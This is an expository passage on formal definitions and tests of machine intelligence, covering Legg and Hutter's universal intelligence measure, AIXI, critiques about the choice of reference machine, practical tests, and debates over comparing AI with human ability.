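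The agent's success is the total reward it collects, so which of two agents does better can depend on when we stop counting. Suppose agent A quickly finds a way to get a reward of 0.9 per turn. Agent B explores for 80 turns, getting only 0.2 per turn, and then gets 1 on every turn. After 100 turns A has about 90 and B has 36, but after 1,000 turns A has about 900 and B has 936. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a stopping point by considering only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. For example, an environment might give up to 1/2 on the first turn, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third, and so on forever.

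For the "wide range", Legg and Hutter take every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. There are infinitely many, so giving each the same weight above zero would make the total infinite. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers, but its fifth value is 58. IQ tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward people for using Occam's razor, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to do the same.

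They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low $K$, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have a very high one, because no program much shorter than the full list will reproduce them. Each extra bit of $K$ halves an environment's weight. The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is then

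$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $E$ is the set of environments, $\mu$ is one of them, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect there.

Legg and Hutter argue, without calculating exact scores, that the formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. A program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, and also outscores Deep Blue, which receives little reward outside chess. Planning ahead raises the score further. In one environment, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and receive a larger one for sliding down on the next turn. A program that considers only the next reward rests and receives 0.047 over the first two turns, while one that considers the next two rewards climbs and receives 0.25.

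### A ranking that depends on the machine

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C. A specialist earns the full reward in A and nothing elsewhere, while a generalist earns half the reward in each. The shortest programs have different lengths on two reference machines:

| Environment | $K$, machine 1 | Weight | $K$, machine 2 | Weight | Specialist earns | Generalist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
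| A | 2 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.031 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 | 0.125 | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 5 | 0.031 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

On machine 1, the specialist scores 0.25 and the generalist 0.203, so the specialist is more intelligent. On machine 2, the specialist scores only 0.031 and the generalist still scores 0.203, so the ranking reverses even though both agents behave as before.

A reference machine is much like a programming language. A task that takes one line in a language designed for lists may take a page in one designed for logic. But any general-purpose machine can imitate any other if it first runs a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator to any $K$. This result, the invariance theorem, makes the choice of machine unimportant for many purposes. The choice matters more for the weights, because they halve with every added bit. A difference of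 3 bits, as for A and C, changes a weight by a factor of 8, and a translator of 100 bits allows factors of up to $2^{100}$. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change which of two agents scores higher.

### AIXI and the sum nobody can compute

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen so far and weights them as the measure does, giving simpler ones more weight. It works out every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Legg and Hutter derived their formula from the equations for AIXI, so its perfect score follows from the definition and is not independent evidence that the measure is right.

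Nobody can build AIXI or calculate the sum exactly, because no general method can compute $K$. To show that a 50-bit program is the shortest for some environment, a tester would have to run every shorter program and check that none produces it. But some programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can identify all of them. A tester who finds a 50-bit program therefore knows that $K$ is at most 50, but may never know whether it is less.

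Legg and Hutter distinguish a definition from a test, and they don't consider this a flaw in a definition. They compare their definition with that of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no pattern that would let someone compress it, even though no one can check for every pattern. If they instead defined randomness by a fixed list of statistical tests, someone could design a regular sequence that passed them all.

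*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses Legg and Hutter's formula to treat human-level AI and superintelligence as regions on one continuous scale with AIXI at the upper end, and argues that the scale makes an exact threshold for either unnecessary. This doesn't require calculating a score, but it assumes that the order along the scale is meaningful, and that order depends on the reference machine.

### Machines designed to favour one agent

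Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, shows how far a badly chosen machine can distort the score. He describes a machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces whatever environment the designer wants to favour. Every other working program must begin with a long string of zeros. With ten zeros, the favoured environment has a weight of 1/2 and all the others together have at most 1/1,024. A designer who favours chess this way would give Deep Blue nearly the highest possible score. The machine can still run every possible program, so it meets Legg and Hutter's formal requirements.

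Hibbard shows that weighting all environments equally can give every agent the same measured intelligence. For example, an agent might face a box with two buttons, each of which gives a reward of either 1 or 0, and be allowed a single press. Each button gives 1 in two of the four possible boxes, so every agent averages 0.5 whichever button it presses.

Hibbard proves the same for much longer interactions. He considers machines with a fixed number of internal states that never return to the same state. For every machine that gives a reward of 1 when the agent takes a certain action in a certain state, another gives no reward at that point but is otherwise identical. The agent cannot tell them apart until it is too late to use the information, because that state never recurs. If all such machines count equally, past rewards don't help predict future ones, and no agent does better than chance.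 This is a version of the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that all methods of a certain kind perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

Some critics concluded from these theorems that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems assume equal weights, which their measure does not use. The reply is correct. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) extend it in *No Free Lunch versus Occam’s Razor in Supervised Learning*, arguing that a preference for simplicity lets a learning method succeed on all the problems people find interesting, because those problems have some structure. Hibbard does not dispute that useful weights must favour predictable environments. But simplicity must be defined relative to a reference machine, and the reply does not answer his objection about the choice of that machine.

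### Bad beliefs and bad measures

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found that the reference machine also matters for AIXI itself, because it determines how likely AIXI considers each environment at the start. For any policy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing, they constructed a reference machine that makes AIXI dogmatic. This machine assigns a high prior probability to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it.

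AIXI then follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It never finds out whether the threat is real, because the only way to check is to disobey. If the policy predicts every third digit of a binary sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, a dogmatic AIXI will be right a third of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time. On the original scale, an AIXI with beliefs like these can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible intelligence.

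Changing the measure while keeping AIXI fixed has the same effect. Leike and Hutter take the first action AIXI would choose and design an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and any other action leads to full reward forever. If this environment has a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores nearly the maximum under some choice of universal machine.

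They also describe a machine that scrambles an agent's early actions so thoroughly that, on average, no action is better than another. An agent with a limited lifetime gets the same score whatever it does. This comes close to a machine Hibbard had thought would be interesting to build, on which all agents have almost the same measured intelligence.

Pareto dominance, which ranks systems without weights, does not avoid the problem either. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another when all computable environments are included. For any two agents that act differently at a point where it affects their reward, there is an environment that rewards one of them forever from that point and gives the other nothing. The specialist and the generalist are a small example, since each gets more reward than the other in some environment.

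### Whether ordinary machines would disagree

These results prove that bad reference machines exist, but they don't show that a sensible tester would choose one. Legg and Hutter suggest allowing only simple machines, and expect that switching between them would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. The toy case gives their view some support, because the generalist's score did not change. An agent that earned 0.6 in each of the three environments would also beat the generalist on both machines. An agent that is much more capable than another across many environments should still rank higher after most reasonable changes of machine, but the ranking of agents with different strengths may change.

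Nobody has found a rule for identifying the natural machines. Leike and Hutter mention an attempt by Markus Müller, who tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, but the calculation had no solution. Another proposal would accept a machine only if short programs can translate between it and a standard one in both directions, but someone has to choose the standard. Requiring short translators may also fail to exclude dogmatic machines. Leike and Hutter estimate that a dogmatic machine that keeps AIXI following a given policy as long as AIXI expects more than 0.001 of the maximum reward needs a translator of only about 10 bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to contain the policy, but a policy of doing nothing takes few bits to state.

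Extra exploration helps AIXI because an agent that occasionally disobeys will discover when a threat is empty. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also recommends it. However, Leike and Hutter warn that a single exploring agent has to take actions it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous, and one mistake can be permanent if the threat is real. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's account of AIXI, had already shown that no agent can learn to do as well in every environment as one that knows the environment from the start. For example, if one of two unmarked doors leads to permanent reward and the other to permanent loss, an agent cannot work out which to open, however intelligent it is. Exploration also changes only the agent, so a tester's choice of machine would still decide how much each environment counts.

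Hibbard's own solution is to write environments in an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, and to set minimum and maximum program lengths. The minimum stops one tiny program from dominating the score, and the arithmetic makes environments more like the physical world, where similar actions usually have similar results. This is a reasonable way to build a test, but it weakens the measure's claim to be universal. The score would show how well an agent copes with worlds like ours, which is closer to Chollet's choice of tasks relevant to people.

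Other critics question the preference for simplicity. Hibbard points out that Occam's razor recommends short answers, whereas the programs in the formula are questions, and longer questions are usually harder. He concedes that weights must eventually shrink as programs get longer, because there are infinitely many programs. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) objects that the formula gives a very high weight to the simplest problems. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The preference is defensible as an assumption about which environments an agent is likely to meet, but much less convincing as a statement of which achievements show the most intelligence.

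*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that the formula also assumes success in one environment is comparable with success in another, because it adds weighted rewards from different environments. A weighted sum of distance, speed and tactics makes the same assumption, but there the tester chooses the weights explicitly. In Legg and Hutter's measure, the weights depend on the choice of reference machine, whose effects are harder to see.

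### Tests that people can run

The C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published in 1998, avoids the problem of programs that never finish. It consists of letter puzzles like those in IQ tests. For example, the sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g, because every other letter moves forward two places in the alphabet (a, c, e, g) while the rest move backward one. The test rates puzzles by a version of complexity that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so running for 1,024 steps adds 10 bits. A tester can then stop a slow program once its running time alone makes it worse than the best one found. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests a similar change to Legg and Hutter's measure, which would give less weight to environments that take long to compute.

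Legg and Hutter praise the C-test but object that the test-taker only watches a sequence and predicts it. In most of life, an agent's actions change what happens next, and it has to decide when to explore. The C-test is still used as a model, and *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) presents a version that uses language models as its reference point.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed an interactive test for people, animals and machines. They call it an "anytime" test because a tester can stop it at any moment, and a longer session gives a better estimate. It starts with simple environments and short trials, then adapts to how well the test-taker does. It also accounts for real time, which Legg and Hutter's formula does not. In a one-minute trial, an agent that acts once a second has 60 turns to explore, while one that needs ten seconds for each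 action has six. Speed can therefore affect how much an agent learns and how much reward it earns, though a fast agent that learns nothing gains little from the extra turns.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, stayed closer to the original formula. They avoided calculating $K$ by choosing environments at random. If a computer builds programs from coin tosses, a particular 10-bit program comes up once in 1,024 attempts, twice as often as a particular 11-bit one. Simple environments therefore appear more often, and the tester can take an ordinary average of the rewards. This method counts every program that produces an environment, not only the shortest, but it requires far less computation. For the C-test, finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program required running more than two trillion programs.

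Their reference machine was BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and they added an instruction for random numbers. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a turn, and about 90% of programs finished in time. To give random behaviour a score of zero, they ran each program twice, once with all its rewards reversed. Most agents played 10,000 sampled programs for up to 100,000 turns each.

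The simplest agent acted at random. The next tracked the average reward of each action and ignored everything else it observed. Three more used versions of Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation. The most advanced, MC-AIXI, approximates AIXI by building a model of its environment and simulating possible futures. In the longest trials, the agents ranked in this order, from lowest to highest score. MC-AIXI also scored higher when the researchers let it simulate more futures on each turn.

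But MC-AIXI lost its advantage in shorter trials, apparently because its complicated model takes longer to learn, and Legg and Veness could not fix this. The other agents kept their order. Trial length therefore determined whether the best final performer or a quicker learner ranked higher. The formula's limit on each environment's total reward implicitly determines the same thing.

Legg and Veness varied BF in several ways, such as using 2, 10 or 20 different values on its memory tape instead of 5, and got much the same results. This is the most direct evidence against the worry about reference machines, but all the versions were similar, and the researchers acknowledge that one basic machine provides only "one data point". The agents ranked in the order the researchers themselves expected, which shows that the test is plausible but not that it measures intelligence.

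The experiment also lends some support to the criticism about simple problems. Almost 40% of valid BF programs had ten symbols or fewer, and those with fewer than five produced environments of little interest. But a substantial share had 20 or more symbols, and by 30 symbols many environments seemed incomprehensible to the researchers. A person might do badly in such environments without being unintelligent in any ordinary sense. Legg and Hutter had wondered whether people would beat learning programs in complicated environments. In one later experiment with simple environments, people did no better than Q-learning.

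*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) moves further from the original. To study how much energy intelligence requires, it replaces the infinite sum with a sum over a finite list of tasks, each scored from 0 to 1 and weighted by difficulty. Anyone can calculate this sum, but the tester again chooses the tasks and weights.

### Resources and growth rates

Ben Goertzel, an artificial general intelligence researcher, wanted a definition that suited people and practical AI systems, which are good at some kinds of task and poor at others. In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), he defines "pragmatic general intelligence" as an agent's ability to achieve goals in environments, given stated probabilities for both. A tester can then specify, for example, that the agent will mostly face hospital tasks. Scores based on different probabilities are not directly comparable,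 but readers can see the assumptions behind them.

Goertzel also defines an efficient version, which divides by the computing resources an agent uses. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 with 100 units of computation and another scores 0.3 with 10. Dividing gives 0.006 for the first and 0.03 for the second, so the second now ranks higher. This resembles MIRI's optimisation power divided by resources, but Goertzel's numerator is based on success over many goals, while MIRI's is based on the rarity of one outcome.

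Legg and Hutter consider resource limits in a definition of intelligence either superfluous or wrong. If such limits are unavoidable in reality, a definition based on performance already reflects them. If engineers discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines using it were intelligent. They also argue that we would not call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Hibbard agrees with Wang that limited resources are essential to intelligence, and notes that the physical universe seems to be finite. The rat example is a good argument against dividing performance by resources, but it does not show that resources are irrelevant. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence per unit of computation as a central goal for AI research, so a measure of efficiency can be useful as a separate figure.

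Hibbard proposed a different kind of measure in 2011, based on a game in which agents compete to predict sequences of symbols against opponents trying to outwit them. The general idea is to measure an agent by how fast the running times of the competitors it defeats can grow. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021), by Samuel Alexander and Hibbard, separates this idea from Hibbard's particular way of measuring growth, which they call somewhat arbitrary.

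One agent might defeat every competitor whose running time grows no faster than the square of the number of turns, which allows about a million steps over 1,000 turns. Another might also defeat competitors whose running time grows with the cube, which allows about a billion. Some of Alexander and Hibbard's versions use big-O notation, which ignores constant factors, so a competitor that always takes 100 times as many steps belongs to the same class. These versions classify agents by growth rate instead of giving each a single number. The measures need no weights for different environments because they consider only one kind of game. They are more exact than universal intelligence but much narrower, since a system that excels at outwitting predictors might be unable to find its way across a room.

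### Distance, speed and tactics in the formula

Of the three-part definition's elements, universal intelligence represents distance best, mainly as breadth. The measure needs no list of tasks, and an agent with only one skill scores poorly on any reference machine that does not favour it. Difficulty counts for much less. An environment whose shortest program has 1,000 bits gets a weight of $2^{-1000}$, so even the only agent able to master it would gain almost nothing. Legg and Hutter also separate complexity from difficulty. If a very complex environment gives the full reward whatever an agent does, even an agent that does nothing gets the full score there. A difficult environment, in their view, is one that has no simple good solution. They deliberately weight environments by complexity instead, because Occam's razor applies to explanations of the environment and not to solutions.

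Learning raises an agent's score only through the reward it brings. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent earns a reward each time it changes its action, and the reward halves every turn. An agent that repeats the same action for ten turns before noticing the pattern has lost more than 99% of what it could have earned. Hibbard points out that giving later rewards less weight suits simple environments better than complicated ones, where even the best agents need many turns to learn and may miss most of the available reward while doing so. An agent's score can depend more on lucky early choices in simple environments than on good choices in hard ones.

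The formula has no term for knowledge. It gives an agent that starts with the right habits as much credit as one that learns them at once, so it does not make Chollet's distinction between built-in knowledge and learning. Leike and Hutter note that a table of AIXI's actions for enough early turns would score almost as high as AIXI, which makes the table as intelligent as any agent that reasons its way to the same actions. Legg and Hutter accept this result, answering Block's objection about lookup tables by saying that they do not care how a machine works if it can solve a huge range of problems.

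The score does not depend on working speed because the agent and environment take turns. An agent that thinks for a century before each action gets the same score as one that chooses each of the same actions in a millisecond. This is consistent with the argument against counting speed as intelligence, but it makes the score a poor guide to what a system could do before a deadline.

Tactical skill counts because the agent has to choose actions, and averaging over many environments reduces the effect of luck. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or no?", handing over the note each time the player answers "Yes". After twelve rounds, "Yes" is the sensible answer, but in the thirteenth the stranger shoots anyone who gives it. A player who foolishly says "No" survives, but the same habit would lose money in all the simpler games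 where the pattern continues, and those games have more weight in the average. However, the final score does not separate good choices from good information, so two agents with equal scores may need different improvements.

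## Comparing humans with AI systems

Legg and Hutter's measure applies to any agent, so a test derived from it ought to place people and programs on one scale. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) tried this with a simplified version of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test. They gave it to 20 people and to Q-learning, a simple learning method that Legg and Veness also tested, and the people and the program scored about the same.

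### One test for people and a program

The test used small worlds of three to nine connected cells. On each turn, the player moved to a neighbouring cell or stayed put. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved through the same cells in a repeating pattern, leaving positive and negative rewards behind them. The player could see everything but had to work out which character was which in order to follow Good and avoid Evil. Scores could range from −1 to 1, and random moves would average 0.

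Each candidate played seven worlds, with 20 turns in the smallest and 80 in the largest, for a total of 350 turns. At four seconds a turn, that takes a person about 23 minutes. The people saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a skull and crossbones for Evil would have given them a hint that the program didn't get.

Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.09 for Q-learning's lead, so people cannot have had a large advantage in these worlds. Both scored lower when the characters' pattern was more complex, with a correlation between complexity and reward of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning. This suggests that the scores were not just noise.

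The human participants were PhD students, researchers and teaching staff from a university department. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues blamed the test for the result and did not conclude that Q-learning was as intelligent as these participants. Most of the test's worlds had very simple patterns, and Good and Evil never reacted to what the player did, so people had no chance to use social skills and little chance to build on earlier knowledge.

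A researcher who always rejected a test when a program did too well on it could never discover that a program was intelligent. In this case, though, there was other evidence against the test, since the same people could also teach a class or plan a journey, which Q-learning could not do. The fault also lies partly in Legg and Hutter's formula, which gives almost no weight to worlds that reward conversation and teaching because they need long programs to describe.

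### Choosing fair conditions

Even on identical tasks, people and the Q-learning program started with different advantages. The researchers chose the program's two main settings by trying 400 combinations for 1,000 sessions each, in episodes of 10,000 turns. If each session was one episode, the program had 4 billion turns of practice. But its advantage is small if we count information instead of turns, as Chollet proposes, because choosing one of 400 combinations conveys fewer than 9 bits. People had the advantage that they could carry ideas from one world to the next, while the program started afresh each time.

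It is hard to present the same task to people and AI systems because their senses differ. A tester can show a maze as a picture, which suits people because they can see a route at a glance, or as a list of wall coordinates, which suits a program that reads only text. Giving the list to both would be equal in one sense, but it would mostly test whether people can draw a maze from coordinates. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues kept the task the same and adapted its appearance to each group, which is fairer but relies on the tester's judgement that neither version is easier.

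Memory and tools raise a similar problem. If a tester bans pencil and paper, a person has to multiply large numbers in their head, while a language model can write out every step of its reasoning. Allowing a pencil makes the comparison fairer in arithmetic, but in a test of remembering a list of words, the person could write the list down, and the test would no longer measure memory.

Giving people and AI systems equal time can favour either side. On METR's RE-Bench, AI systems did better with two hours and people did better with 32 hours. Equal money usually favours machines on short tasks, because $100 might buy an hour of a specialist's work or hundreds of attempts by a model. But on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's best run cost far more per game than the human testers did.

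Prior exposure is the hardest condition to equalise. A tester can restart a model so that it remembers nothing of the last session, which is impossible with a person, but cannot easily remove what the model learned in training. People also need less explanation of some tasks because they have taken exams before. Giving both sides the same one-line instruction favours whichever has seen that kind of test before, so it may be fairer to let each side practise until it understands the task.

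The way a tester groups questions also affects the measured gap between humans and machines. Suppose a person gets 95% of simple additions right and a machine gets 99.9%. If each question contains ten additions and counts as correct only when all ten are right, the person's score falls to 60% and the machine's to 99%. The gap grows from 5 percentage points to 39, although neither has become better or worse at adding.

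The result also depends on which people take part. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers often use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers, and then report the result as the human level. They cite GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions on which specialists average about 70% and leading models scored 85% to 88%. If the human group were a random sample of the world's adults, most participants would be guessing, and the same models would appear much further ahead.

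No single set of conditions suits every purpose. An employer choosing between a person and a machine should let each use its normal tools and compare the cost of acceptable work, but the employer will learn little about either one's unaided memory from the result.

### Ability profiles on general scales

Rating what each question demands can make results less dependent on a particular test. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides 18 scales for this. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes to read and complete. A rating of 0 means the question does not require the ability, and the highest rating is "5 or above".

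The researchers used GPT-4o, a language model, to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on the scales, which produced 289,944 ratings. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

They then tested 15 language models and estimated each one's ability on every scale as the level at which it had a 50% chance of success, much like METR's time horizon. To stop a question's other demands from distorting the result, they used only questions where no other demand was rated higher than the one being measured. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science.

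A profile is a set of 18 such numbers, and it can explain failures that an average hides. Suppose a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is too low, even though the other three are higher than needed.

The ability estimates also depend less than average accuracy does on the mix of easy and hard questions. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the natural-science questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating the hardest of them 500 times would push its average below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. The ability estimate stays the same when other models join the comparison, unlike an IQ, which changes when the population does.

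Profiles also helped to predict which questions a model would get right. Given one question a model answered correctly and one it got wrong, a program using the ratings gave the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 81% for new tasks and 75% for entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained on the text of the questions matched the program on familiar tasks but reached only 79% on new ones. The scales therefore meet Carnap's requirement of fruitfulness better than most benchmark averages do. The 15 models are now old, and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, could already answer many of the hardest questions, so testing newer systems would require harder ones.

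### Human levels and the width of the human range

These scales do not say how many people can reach each level. Romero and colleagues tried to add this by tying each level to the share of the world's population that would succeed:

$$L = -\log_B p.$$

Here $p$ is the share of people who would answer correctly and $B$ is the base of the scale. If $B$ is 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, one in 100 at level 2, and one in 1,000 at level 3.

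Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate how the whole world would do, based on results from school assessments and reasoning tests and taking account of age, schooling and language. To check the method, they had the models predict a full group's results from those of a subgroup. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, a set of reasoning tests, and 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. The models' TIMSS predictions correlated with the true results at about 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroups' unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83. The adjustment therefore seems to have made the ranking of the TIMSS questions worse, and estimating results for the whole world is harder than predicting those of a full group from a subgroup.

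The base also differed greatly between abilities, from about 32 for the length of a question to 5.1 for knowledge and close to 1 for comprehension. By the formula, level 3 would mean one person in about 33,000 for length but one in about 130 for knowledge. Higher levels of comprehension excluded hardly anyone. A system rated 3 on every scale might look balanced but would be much more exceptional by human standards on some scales than on others.

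The formula also implies that "human level" covers a wide range. With base 10, a one-in-a-million person is five levels above a one-in-ten person. The world has about eight billion people, so the human range ends just below level 10. If nobody can answer a question, $p$ is zero and the formula gives no level. A tester can still call such a question superhuman, but cannot tell from the number of people who succeed how far above the human range it lies.

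The range of human ability looks wider in some activities than in others. An untrained adult might take twice as long as a champion to run 100 metres, but would lose every game to a chess champion. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past progress in AI, has used the history of games as evidence that the human range can be wide, since chess programs took decades to get from beginner level to beating the world champion. Years are an imperfect measure of the range, because a program crosses it sooner if developers spend more on it. But the example shows that a system that beats an ordinary person can still be far from beating the best.

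### The case against a single scale

A profile can show a system above the human range on one ability and below it on another. Judging whether the system or humans are more intelligent overall requires combining the abilities, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that there is no non-arbitrary way to do this. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and argue that there is no correct way to list or weight the many kinds of goal and environment. Two equally reasonable models might therefore give the same system very different scores.

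Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to using human performance as the standard. People learn language easily but are poor at abstract logic and cannot calculate 100 digits of pi in their heads. A standard based on what people do well will make other kinds of mind look deficient. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities beyond any human's with mistakes that few people would make. For example, an image classifier might confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. People don't treat optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence, and on this view one bizarre error doesn't show that a machine lacks it either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject broad conclusions from a machine's IQ score for the same reason.

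Different weights for reasoning and memory can reverse the order of two minds, so comparing the choice of weights with the arbitrary choice of the metre doesn't answer the objection. Romero and colleagues point out that the people who introduced the metre based it on the distance from the North Pole to the equator and could have chosen something else, but a different unit would have multiplied every length by the same factor and left their order unchanged.

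The argument still allows some overall rankings. A system that Pareto-dominates another can be ranked above it without weights, and many other pairs will keep the same order under any weights that someone would seriously propose. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible standard. A single number also loses less information when abilities are correlated, as they are among the language models that Ilić and Gignac studied. But that correlation describes differences between models and does not show that people fall on the same scale.

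Even language models differ from one another in ways that a single score doesn't show. Zhou and colleagues found that very large models scored higher on knowledge than small ones, while models trained to reason step by step, including some small ones, did better at logic and mathematics. Which of two models ranks higher could therefore depend on whether the tester cares more about knowledge or reasoning. GPT-5's scores on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities were also uneven, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories.

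Open-ended work is harder to place on a profile because someone has to judge it. Suppose an AI system attempts the research question behind an unpublished paper and does all the engineering itself, but the researchers who wrote the paper judge that the result is not acceptable as research. They may be right, but they may also prefer their own approach to the question.

The comparison would be fairer if other human researchers also attempted the question and independent judges assessed every result without knowing who produced it. Reviewers also reject many papers by people, so a rejection alone does not show that a system is below human level.

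### Whether general intelligence has already arrived

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four researchers at the University of California, San Diego, think that machines have already reached general, human-level intelligence. (This Chen is the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, not the Chen who defined intelligence by prediction and benefit.) Their commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, appeared in Nature in February 2026. They start by defining general intelligence in terms of a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", as quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

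The four researchers accept that any exact threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary, but they think it is enough to have clear cases, such as people, who have it, and pocket calculators, which don't. We credit other people with general intelligence because of how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. The researchers say language models now provide stronger evidence of this kind than we demand of any individual person.

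The commentary also rejects several extra requirements for intelligence. A system need not set its own goals, because an oracle that answers only when asked could still be intelligent. It need not have a body, because we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio. It also need not learn from few examples. The commentary argues that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took one year.

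The chess example shows how much the conclusion depends on the definition of intelligence. Both masters have the same skill, as the commentary says. But under Chollet's definition, the one who needed a year is more intelligent if both started with similar knowledge and practised equally hard each year. Someone who accepts this definition can agree with every claim about what language models can do and still reject the conclusion.

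Vannacci (2026) replied in Nature, in *AI and the human mind*, that the commentary wrongly treats people and language models as two similar black boxes. We do not fully understand how human minds produce behaviour, but engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, without adding intelligence to the explanation. He would accept that a system had artificial general intelligence only if its behaviour went beyond what its known mechanism could explain.

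This standard is too strict. People would still be intelligent even if neuroscientists explained every human thought in terms of brain cells. Knowing that a model predicts text is also not enough to determine which problems it will solve, so Zhou and colleagues needed thousands of test questions to find out.

In a comment under the Daily Nous article, the philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better argument. He compared judging intelligence to judging fruit in a shop. A quick look is usually enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if the shopper knows that many people are making convincing imitations. Similarly, good answers may justify conclusions about a person that they don't justify about a machine, because we know that people have human brains and that engineers trained the machine to produce such answers. Measurement invariance raises the same problem for IQ tests. Maudlin also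 used a giant lookup table, like Block's, to argue that behaviour alone never proves intelligence, but this argument is weaker against a real system that succeeds on a wide range of new problems.

Another commenter, Daniel Story, found an inconsistency in the commentary: the four researchers define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, but say that requiring tasks that involve moving a body is biased towards humans. Story is right if controlling a body counts as a cognitive task. The researchers could avoid the inconsistency by stating which human tasks they include, but they would then have to defend their list, as Hendrycks and colleagues had to when they left out touch and motor skill.

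In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) object to comparing AI with individual people at all. They regard human intelligence as social, collective and embodied. A scientist relies on colleagues, books and instruments, and no individual could build a modern aeroplane alone. A language model also depends on other people, since its training data come from millions of them. A tester who compares a model with a whole research institute should give the model its usual tools and perhaps many copies of itself. Comparing one person with one model is still useful for deciding, for example, whether a student should ask a tutor or a chatbot for help.

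### What each definition allows a tester to say

Suppose Maya and an AI system both learn a newly invented card game. After 20 practice games, Maya wins half her games against a fixed opponent and takes 30 seconds a move. The system reaches the same standard after 5 practice games and takes one second a move, but its developers had already trained it on thousands of other card games.

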